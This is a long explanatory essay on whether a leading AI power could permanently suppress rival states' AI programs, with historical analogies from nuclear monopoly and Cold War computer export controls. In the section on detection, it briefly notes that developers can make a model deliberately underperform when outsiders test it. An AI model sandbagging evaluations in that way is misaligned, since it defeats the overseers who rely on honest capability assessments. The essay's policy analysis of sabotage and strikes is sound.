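# Could a Leading AI Power Permanently Suppress Rival States' AI Programs?

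## What permanent suppression would require

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, make the most capable AI. Both governments treat a lead in AI as a source of economic and military power, and since about 2024 prominent Americans have spoken of a race that one side will win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects examples, including a recommendation from a commission that advises Congress on China to start a program like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.

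Losing an AI race is final only if the leading state can suppress its rivals indefinitely. If it can only slow them, they may eventually catch up. A state that expects a final defeat has a reason to start a war while it still can, so whether suppression can be permanent is an urgent question even for people who doubt that anyone will win. From here on, suppression means keeping a rival state's AI program well below the leader's level against the rival's will.

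### The parts of an AI program

A state needs many specialized chips to build a leading AI model. A few very expensive factories make these chips, and they depend on foreign suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Data centers house the chips, and power plants supply the electricity. Staff plan the training run, which is the long computation that forms a model from data, and devise the algorithms, which determine how much ability a given amount of computing yields. The finished model is a file of numbers called the weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it.

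A hostile state can get at these parts in different ways, and the rival can replace some far more easily than others.

| Part | What a hostile state can do | How the rival recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse to sell them, or destroy them | Smuggles them, rents them abroad or makes its own |
| Chip factories | Withhold machines and servicing; sabotage or bomb the plant | Rebuilds over years, and relearns whatever foreign suppliers used to do |
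| Data centers | Damage the building, the cooling or the network | Rebuilds, or spreads the work over other sites |
| Power | Cut lines or hit generating plants | Repairs them, or generates on site |
| Staff | Hire them away, threaten them or kill them | Trains new people |
| Algorithms | Keep its own methods secret | Rediscovers them, reads published work or steals them |
| Model weights | Corrupt the rival's copies and guard its own | Restores a backup, trains again or steals the leader's |

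A rival's AI program is most vulnerable in its supply of computing hardware. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, calls compute (chips and their processing power) the most important ingredient and argues that talent, data and algorithms are useless without enough of it. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter chip controls. Still, the point about compute is hard to dispute for the largest models.

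An embargo cannot take away knowledge that engineers already have, and engineers who lack a method can work it out again. If the United States led in AI, it could not deprive China of talent either. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, counts about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers at Chinese organizations and 32 percent at American ones. Running the largest training runs is a narrower skill than that count measures, but people learn it by doing the work.

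Theft mostly helps the side that is behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security whose top level requires withstanding the best-resourced state attackers. They put AI companies at about level two or three, and doubt that a few months of quick fixes would get any of them to level four. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. A leader that bombed every foreign data center but guarded its own model weights poorly might still lose its advantage if the thief had chips left to run the stolen model.

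### Four means of holding a rival back

Export controls are the least violent means of suppression. They are laws that require a license to sell listed goods, technology or services to certain countries or firms. The main example in AI is the American controls on chips for China, in force since 2022. Such controls limit what a rival can add, but the chips it already owns keep working. The United States and its allies make the best chips and the machines for making them, so a democratic leader would start with a strong advantage in using export controls. An autocratic leader would have to restrict different goods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open question how far China could slow chipmaking elsewhere by withholding raw minerals.

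The next option is covert sabotage, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how it might work. Spies would first learn what the rival is building. Planted or blackmailed insiders would then tamper with the weights, the training data or a chip factory, while hackers degraded the training run so that the model performed poorly. Secrecy lowers the risk of war, since the victim may blame its own engineers for the poor result. But it also limits the damage, because a saboteur who wants to stay hidden cannot wreck everything at once, and a victim who finds the intruder will block that route.

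A state can also threaten to act and hope that it never has to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their proposal for mutual deterrence in AI on such threats. Barnett and Scher say that such a threat requires a red line that both sides understand and the threatening state can monitor, the ability to carry out the threat, the will to do it, and an opponent who weighs gains and losses as expected. A threat can therefore replace action only while the sabotage or missiles behind it look usable.

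Strikes on data centers have already happened. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings's *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*. The attacks damaged structures and interrupted power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Those sites were outside the United States, whereas a strike on a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power.

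### Decisive strategic advantage

Some writers expect a leader in AI to become so strong that a rival's defenses no longer matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), argued that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use that lead to stop others from catching up, especially in fields essential to its security. The result might be what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. He thought it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it head off challenges from within. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* says a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

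*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument for expecting such an advantage from AI, using the writings of people who believe it. In their account, AI systems take over AI research, so progress depends mainly on how good the best existing systems are. The leader has the best systems, so its lead grows. It uses that lead to develop new weapons and defenses, perhaps including ways to disable nuclear forces. Finally, it stops all other AI programs by threat or attack, making its position permanent.

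Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how large the lead would have to be. If AI ability were measured in levels, a state at level 30 could plausibly dominate one at level 15, but it is much less plausible that a state could dominate a rival one level down. The leader would then need a wide lead, and theft, distillation and sabotage all narrow leads. Leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's (2014) summary of a chapter by Bostrom. A lead that short could be decisive only if AI progress became very fast just as the leader pulled away, which Bostrom thought might happen.

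Even a wide gap may not be enough. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025), points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where a far stronger state failed to achieve its political aims. The comparison is only partly apt. Those wars aimed to install or protect a government, while a leader suppressing a rival's AI program would only have to disable its machines and keep them disabled, without changing its politics. But suppression may be harder in another respect, because none of those opponents had nuclear weapons.

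A state with a decisive strategic advantage could probably suppress its rivals, but until it gains that advantage, it has only ordinary means of holding back a rival that may be close behind.

A leading AI power may not need force to keep its lead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) modeled two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they own. Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some runs, technology spread and the follower caught up. In others, the leader's earnings paid for more hardware, wider use improved its AI, and a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance.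 The follower's countermeasures worked much better early, while the gap was small. The model assumes that AI can replace human labor perfectly and stays under control, so it shows that lasting dominance without force is possible, but not how likely it is. A leader that dominant would not need to suppress its rivals, though suppressing them would also be easier.

### Delay and denial

Delay postpones the rival's success, while denial prevents it for as long as the campaign lasts. If a missile destroys a data center that takes two years to rebuild, the attacker gains at most two years, and less if the rival can move the work to other sites. To deny the rival a data center altogether, the attacker has to strike again each time a new one nears completion.

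People who talk about winning in AI often mean delaying rivals. Anthropic argues that tighter American policy could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese developers, and it rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further, arguing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Amadori et al.). Both positions can be right. A two-year delay is very valuable if something happens in that time that permanently changes the contest, such as a treaty, a new government in the rival state or a decisive strategic advantage for the leader. Otherwise, the leader has to stay ahead for the next two years as well.

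### Five conditions

To permanently suppress a rival's AI program, the leading power must detect it, be able to attack it, attack again whenever it recovers, bear the burden of doing so, and survive retaliation.

Detecting rival AI programs is fairly easy at present, because the largest training runs need many thousands of advanced chips. Barnett and Scher warn that this could change, for instance if a small amount of further training were enough to make an existing model dangerously capable. According to KatjaGrace's summary, Bostrom expected large projects to be easy to monitor but small projects that were secret from the start to be hard to trace. Besides finding a facility, the leader has to know how capable its models are, which is difficult because a developer can make a model perform badly on purpose when outsiders test it.

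A state's ability to attack a rival's data centers depends on where they are and how well they are fortified. The Modern War Institute at West Point observes that most American and Chinese data centers are inside their own country's borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. A state that feared missile strikes could also build underground. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that burying a leading project deep underground would raise its total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and they say the site would be very hard to enlarge later.

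How often the leader must attack again depends on what Barnett and Scher call breakout time, the time a state needs to succeed once it starts in earnest. The leader has to detect a revived program and act within that time. Destroying chip factories lengthens breakout time, since the rival must rebuild them before it can make new chips for its data centers. Algorithmic progress shortens it by reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given level of capability.

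The harms include lost trade, strained alliances and, in a violent campaign, deaths. These would recur, and the leading state would have to maintain political support for suppression despite them for decades. Barnett and Scher say that a worldwide halt to dangerous AI work would have to withstand changes of government better than the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018. An autocracy faces fewer elections, but it can still have a succession crisis or a revolt. Amadori and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a state that wins an AI race could remain stable internally.

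A rival could retaliate without nuclear weapons by attacking the leader's data centers, which are as fragile as its own, and a state that believes it is about to fall permanently behind has a strong motive to do so. A nuclear-armed rival might also keep a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Barnett and Scher list this among the ways a national project to dominate through superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks) could fail.

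### The arithmetic of "permanent"

The leader has to meet all five conditions every year, and small yearly risks add up. Suppose the rival has a probability *p* of escaping control in any one year. The probability that control still holds after *n* years is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a 5% yearly risk of failure, the chance that control survives is about 36% after 20 years (0.95^20) and about 8% after 50. Control would more likely than not have failed by the fourteenth year. The 5% figure is not pessimistic, because the yearly risk would be 4.9% even if each of the five conditions had a 99% chance of holding in a given year, independently of the others.

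| Yearly risk of escape | Control holds after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

To have a 90% chance of suppressing a single rival for 50 years, the leader would have to hold the yearly risk of escape to about one in 500. With three rivals, each with its own 5% yearly risk, the chance that none has escaped after 20 years falls to about 5%.

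The calculation assumes that an escape is final, that the risk is the same every year, and that one year's outcome has no bearing on the next. The last assumption is doubtful, because a leader that overlooks a hidden site this year will probably overlook it next year too, and a leader with excellent intelligence will tend to keep that advantage. If the yearly risk is fixed but unknown, and equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the chance that control lasts 50 years is about 31% instead of 8%. This is because control has about a 60% chance of lasting that long if the risk is 1%.

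The assumption of a constant yearly risk matters most. The risk could rise as better algorithms allow smaller, easily hidden programs to succeed. Barnett and Scher see that danger but say it might not materialize, because new ideas may get harder to find and years of secret research may put the leader's methods out of rivals' reach. The risk could also fall. If it began at 5% and halved every year, the chance that control would never fail would be about 90%. People who believe in a decisive strategic advantage are in effect predicting this kind of decline, with each year of dominance making the next one safer. If the yearly risk instead settles at any fixed level above zero, the chance that control survives falls toward zero over time.

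## Plans to stop the Soviet and Chinese atomic bombs, 1945 to 1969

From July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one, the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons. This technological lead was as striking as any that writers now imagine for AI. American officials who wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb could buy up the world's uranium, guard the designs, negotiate international control of atomic energy, or attack. They tried all of these except attacking, and the monopoly lasted four years. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear plants before China had a bomb, and in 1969 the Soviet Union threatened to attack them.

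### Buying up the ore

A bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors make from uranium, or uranium enriched in the rare isotope U-235, so both routes start with uranium ore. Physics Today's *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco* reports that American geologists thought usable deposits were rare enough to justify trying to control them all. In June 1944 the American and British governments created the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, another possible nuclear fuel, wherever they could. Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, who also directed the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, the project had acquired about 9,100 metric tons of material by January 1947, 68.3% of it from the Belgian Congo.

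In December 1945, Groves calculated in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of the uranium coming from producing countries. But that share covered only existing mines. The group had only 35% of the large low-grade deposits that states might develop in ten years or more if they ignored cost, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. Groves thought Russia probably could not exploit its poor ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", and he told his superiors that total control of the world's supply was impossible.

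Stalin did disregard the costs. The Soviet Union used forced labor to mine uranium at home and in Czechoslovakia, and it opened mines in eastern Germany that became some of the largest in the world. The Trust could not buy ore in any of these places. Jonathan Helmreich's history *Gathering rare ores* (1986) describes an effort to monopolize the free world's supply, but such a monopoly could not cut off a program that had mines in Soviet-controlled territory.

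The scheme may still have delayed the Soviet atomic program. Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. Soviet teams had found roughly that much uranium oxide in occupied Germany earlier in 1945, and Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, reportedly thought the find had saved about a year. If so, uranium was scarce at the start, and the shortage slowed the program until the new mines opened.

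### Secrets and forecasts

The United States also tried to keep its methods secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 closed American nuclear research even to Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. By then Soviet agents already had the most valuable secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet device closely followed that design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program a year or two. It could not save more because the Soviets still had to build reactors, produce plutonium and train workers.

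Groves was counting on that industrial gap. He suggested that the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years. In a 1948 magazine article quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he still wrote that it lacked the precision industry, skill and scientists to come close to matching the Manhattan Project. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years, which proved nearly right.

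The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was also wrong, though by less than Groves. In July 1949 it put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on August 29, 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris a few days later, yet the CIA repeated its old forecast on September 20. *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (Wolk, 2000) recounts that even after the air samples, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson preferred for a while to think that a laboratory had exploded by accident.

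A leader who expects to stay ahead for another decade has little reason to start a war this year. Forecasts that a rival bomb was many years away made it easier to wait, and the bomb came so much sooner than predicted that the United States never faced a clear last chance to act.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States also proposed to end national bomb programs by agreement. On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Harry Truman, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, beginning with the mines, and would inspect the rest. No great power could veto punishment for its own violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

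The order of these steps meant that other states would have to open their territory and give up their programs while the United States still had its weapons. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which every state would first renounce the bomb and destroy its stocks within three months, and negotiators would settle the controls afterward.

Moscow had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. American scientists would still know how to build a bomb even if the United States gave up its own, while Soviet scientists would have to stop before they had built one. The United States could count on a majority in the United Nations, so without its veto the Soviet Union could be outvoted. Inspectors would also learn the locations of Soviet industry and military sites, which American bomber crews needed to know. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb program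 in August 1945 and was unlikely to give it up in return for a promise. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

American officials later doubted that any workable plan could have succeeded. In April 1950 *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy, argued that effective control would require so much Soviet openness that it would amount to changing the Soviet system. The review also warned that a ban on atomic weapons alone would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, which had stronger conventional forces, so the United States also had reason to hesitate over an effective ban.

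### The arguments for preventive war

As the other methods failed, some Americans wanted to fight while their country still had the advantage. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from growing stronger, whereas a preemptive attack answers an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. In the 1940s many officers blurred the two. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, believed that an enemy committed an act of war by building a force meant to destroy the United States, which would make an American first strike self-defense. Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for a preventive nuclear war in a secret memo, and in August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace".

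The idea also reached President Truman through official channels. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini called for a new definition of aggression, so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that Truman should consider the proposal and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him.

Historians disagree about how seriously to take such talk. Marc Trachtenberg's article "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89) argues that the prospect of a shrinking nuclear lead strongly influenced American policy between 1949 and 1954. An H-Diplo roundtable on his work presents this as part of a larger argument that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars believe. The worry was well founded, since the Soviet arsenal grew from one bomb in 1949 to about 120 in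 1953, according to estimates in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which the Indian disarmament group CNDP posted.

But the United States had few bombs during its nuclear monopoly. The Department of Energy (1993) released official totals after the Cold War, and the political scientist Scott Gartner lists higher ones in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | US bombs, Department of Energy | US bombs, Gartner |
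|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The American stockpile was tiny until 1948, and in early 1947 crews still had to assemble the weapons from parts. The first American plan for war with the Soviet Union also relied on bomber bases in Britain, Egypt and India. By the time the stockpile was large enough to do great damage, the monopoly was almost over. Even then, the Harmon Report, a 1949 military study, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy only 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. The attacks might also unite the population and make it more willing to fight, according to the report.

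If America had attacked, the Soviet army could have taken much of Western Europe. Moscow therefore had a way to punish an American attack years before it had a bomb, though the victims would have been America's allies. For this reason, Time's *Background For War* (1950) concluded that a preventive war in 1950 would be a tragic blunder, whatever its morality. The article said Western Europe could be defensible by 1953 if the allies started rearming at once. By then, though, the Soviet Union would have many more bombs.

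In the 1940s, the United States could not have stopped the Soviet nuclear program by bombing only its plants, because it knew little about where they were or how far along they were. It had no spy satellites or high-altitude spy planes. To stop the program by force, it would have had to defeat and probably occupy the Soviet Union, and then keep control of it.

Many Americans also found a surprise attack repugnant. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", and when Anderson advocated preventive war in an interview in 1950, the Air Force removed him from his post. Gentile cautions that Truman, in his memoirs, projected later ideas about deterrence onto a period when the military was planning to win an atomic war. Still, the policy is consistent with what Truman wrote. The National Security Council acknowledged in 1950 that the country was unwilling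 even to threaten to use its atomic superiority to force an agreement on Moscow, and it recommended that the United States work against the Soviet system by "means short of war".

### Washington and the Chinese bomb

China's program looked like an easier target because it was small and the United States could now photograph it. President John F. Kennedy took a strong interest in stopping it. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified records to show that his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA in January 1963 that Kennedy considered a nuclear China intolerable. Another official remembered Kennedy musing about an "anonymous airplane" that might destroy the Chinese plants.

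In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to coerce China into signing a nuclear test ban, ranging from sabotage and blockade to conventional air raids and a tactical nuclear weapon. The covering memo called open force unrealistic, since China might sign and then cheat, and warned that an American attack without Soviet support could escalate. Kennedy therefore tried to win over Moscow, which had fallen out with Beijing. In July 1963 the American envoy Averell Harriman raised the matter with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest and predicted that a bomb would make China "more restrained".

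Taiwan was more willing, and Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down, and he wanted to avoid repeating the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing in December 1963, after Kennedy's death, but it needed so many flights that they suggested looking at a nuclear attack instead.

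Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most careful study of the options in April 1964. A successful attack would remove one reason for India and Japan to build their own bombs. But Johnson estimated that it would delay China by only four or five years, and that China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defenses. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia, and the United States might not have found all the targets.

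That last concern was justified. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China was actually enriching uranium at Lanzhou. According to Johnson's study, which relied on the analysts' work, the Lanzhou plant might be impossible to complete, but it had produced its first suitable uranium in January 1964. A commando raid that destroyed Baotou that spring would not have stopped China's supply of bomb material.

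On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting China test its bomb rather than attacking without provocation, and the president agreed. They left open a joint operation with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador again declined to discuss one. China exploded its bomb on October 16, one day after CIA scientists predicted a test within six to eight months.

According to Burr and Richelson, Johnson held back because he was running for reelection as the candidate of peace, wanted to avoid fighting China over Vietnam, and had little reason to think that a cautious China with a few bombs would change the balance of power. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China, and that the planners had undervalued the effect of an attack on other states' nuclear ambitions. India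 did test a nuclear device in 1974. But Kennedy's worst fears proved wrong, as China did not attack its neighbors with nuclear weapons or use them to drive the United States out of Asia.

### Moscow's threat in 1969

The Soviet Union came to regret China's bomb more than the United States did. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and in August Moscow threatened China's nuclear facilities. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Soviet leaders meant the threat, and they note that one historian argues President Richard Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting an attack.

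Moscow did not attack China's nuclear sites in 1969. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and could have had a few usable weapons, and even a successful raid might have started a long war with the world's most populous country. The threat alone also got China to agree to border talks that autumn, though it did not end the nuclear program. Soviet leaders faced no election and little public criticism, so their restraint suggests that the military risks were enough to deter them, although there is little evidence about their reasoning.

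### Uranium then, chips now

Uranium was a poor choke point because it was more common than the Trust's founders believed, and a government willing to pay could mine low-grade ore. Advanced AI chips are scarce because so few companies can make them. A rival also needs chips in enormous numbers and has to keep replacing them as better ones appear, whereas a state with enough plutonium for a few bombs can already deter an attack. A chip embargo could therefore plausibly last longer than the uranium scheme did. But its planners could repeat Groves's mistake, because a government that ignores cost can run many inferior chips, waste electricity and subsidize factories that would otherwise go bankrupt.

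Finding the right target may be harder with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. The introduction to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two contributors' argument that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure in a narrow niche, while civilian and military AI are deeply intertwined and often work identically. Satellites can find a large data center, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. AI also has no equivalent of the radioactive cloud that revealed the Soviet test. Even with photographs of the plants, American analysts misread China's nuclear program.

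The 1964 case suggests that having more weapons would not have been enough to make a leading power attack. The United States then had about 31,000 nuclear weapons according to CNDP's table, more than a hundred times its 1949 total, and China had none until October. That superiority made an attack easier, but it also made a Chinese bomb easier to tolerate, because American forces could deter China from using it. If an American president in 1946 had had thousands of bombs and good maps of the Soviet plants, he would have been more tempted to attack, but he would still have had to accept heavy losses in Europe and decide what to do with a defeated Soviet Union.

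AI could weaken the case for patience. Lyndon Johnson could tolerate a rival's first bomb because the United States would still be far stronger the next day. A leader who believed that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate all the others would be less reassured by a lead, especially if the rival was only months behind. Kennedy came closer than Johnson to thinking this way about China, and he was also more willing to consider force. Kreps and colleagues' editors point out that fear of a rival gaining a disarming advantage could provoke an attack even if the advantage is imaginary.

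## The Western embargo on computers for the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

In November 1949, about three months after the first Soviet atomic bomb test, the United States and its allies agreed to coordinate an embargo on strategic goods for the communist states. The embargo later covered electronic computers and lasted until 1994, longer than any other attempt to keep computing technology from a major rival. The Soviet Union had its first working electronic computer by 1951, only two years after Britain, yet by the 1980s it trailed the United States in every general type of computer. The embargo was one possible cause, but the Soviet economy handicapped its computer makers in many other ways.

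### How CoCom worked

The allies ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, which met in Paris. It started with seven members in January 1950, and Japan and most of NATO had joined by 1953. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement" that probably never existed in writing. CoCom had no power to punish anyone, and its decisions had to be unanimous.

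CoCom, the committee that coordinated the Western embargo, kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods that might have military uses. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which included computers. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958. It held about 150 items through most of the 1970s.

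A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception, which any other member could block. In 1977 members considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. These figures leave out some of the most awkward sales, because governments settled them privately or never submitted them. The United States was the strictest member, but it also made about half the requests in the 1970s, since American companies sold many of the computers the Soviet bloc wanted. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

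European officials complained that Washington took too long to decide, and some suspected it of stalling to help American companies. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, and a French company eventually won the contract. The United States sometimes compromised to keep the group together. Cain's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how the United States let Britain sell slower computers to the East while strictly controlling sales of faster ones.

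After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the members agreed to allow it no more exceptions to the general embargo, according to the National Academies. They also began to worry less about finished machines than about manufacturing knowledge, which lets a state mass-produce its own computers and stop relying on the seller. Tech Insider's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* reports that in July 1984 they allowed sales of more types of computers but banned exports of the designs and blueprints.

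### The growing Soviet lag

*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman 1979) traces the Soviet lag in computing to choices Soviet leaders made in the 1950s. American businesses were starting to use computers for accounts and records, which created a huge market. Soviet planners and officers saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation and did not press for mass production. The Soviet Union built perhaps 3,000 of its important M-20 and M-220 computers in about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963.

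The table combines Goodman's dates with those in the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985).

| Technology | West | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program electronic computer | 1949 | 1951 | 2 years |
| Large transistor computer (Philco S-2000; M-220) | 1958 | 1964 | 6 years |
| Mid-sized computer with integrated circuits | 1965 | 1972–73 | 7–8 years |
| Supercomputer | 1976 | 1985 at the earliest | At least 9 years |

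In 1985 the CIA estimated that the United States led the Soviet Union by three to five years in memory chips, four to six in microprocessors and minicomputers, seven to eight in mainframes (large general-purpose computers), and about ten in magnetic disks. It based these estimates on when each side first delivered an equivalent product, and thought that accounting for differences in quantity and quality would add several years to the lead. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the agency suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

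Other official estimates vary. A 1983 intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology about five years behind the West overall and up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a 1986 CIA estimate of an eight- to nine-year lag in the semiconductor industry. Because these estimates cover different products and uses, they show that the lag was large but are too rough to track how it changed from year to year.

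Even a constant lag was a serious disadvantage because computers improved so quickly. If the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two years, a country eight years behind would get one-sixteenth as much for the same money.

### Copying, buying and stealing

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to base a new family of mainframes, called Ryad, on IBM's successful System/360. They designed the machines to follow the same instructions as IBM's, so that they could run programs that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars to write, but they did not copy every circuit. Goodman argues that the West had no effective way to withhold this software. Thousands of customers had it, and several Soviet allies had legally bought System/360 computers.

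By 1979 the bloc had several thousand Ryad computers, a great improvement on its earlier machines. But the CIA found that Soviet models in both the first Ryad family and the second, which copied IBM's next line, appeared seven to eight years after their IBM originals. A country that copies computers has to wait for a product to succeed, obtain it, work out how to build it and set up a factory, while the original maker is already developing a replacement. Soviet engineers also copied minicomputers from the American company DEC and microprocessors from Intel.

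The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, helped obtain technology that the bloc could not buy openly. By the early 1980s it had about a thousand officers around the world assigned to stealing technology, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China. They placed agents in Western companies, bribed customs officials and set up dummy companies to place orders. A CIA official said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence operations had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Western governments sometimes intercepted shipments. In 1982, according to the podcast Malicious Life, American customs officers opened a container of chip-making equipment bound for the KGB and replaced the contents with about 6,000 pounds of sand.

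### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Allied companies also knowingly broke the rules. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines worth about $17 million. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. The sale became a public scandal in 1987, and the United States imposed sanctions on Toshiba.

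According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Toshiba had refused Soviet requests until it learned that French companies were selling similar equipment in violation of CoCom's rules. The French government defended those sales partly by arguing that CoCom "did not work very well". Each violation gave other companies a reason to break the rules too, since a company that obeyed them lost the business without keeping the technology from Moscow.

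The military damage is uncertain. American politicians put it at $30 billion, but Merton says that figure rested mainly on an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its whole nuclear submarine fleet. The affair still shows that one small illegal sale can matter, because a navy needs only a few milling machines to improve many propellers. A large AI training run needs thousands of chips, which are harder to supply that way.

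### The Farewell documents and the Siberian pipeline

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom the French code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence about 4,000 photographed documents on the Soviet effort to steal technology. President François Mitterrand told President Ronald Reagan about him that summer. Weiss, then an economist on the National Security Council staff, recounts the episode in *Duping the Soviets* (1996). He proposed using the KGB's shopping lists to slip it altered products that would pass inspection and fail later.

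The most famous claim about this operation is that it blew up a gas pipeline. The columnist William Safire wrote in the Taipei Times (2004) that CIA computer sabotage had caused a huge explosion in Siberia. In a memoir published that year, Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, wrote that the Soviets stole pipeline-control software from a Canadian company after the CIA had altered it. By his account, in the summer of 1982 the software raised the pressure until the pipeline exploded with the force of a small nuclear weapon.

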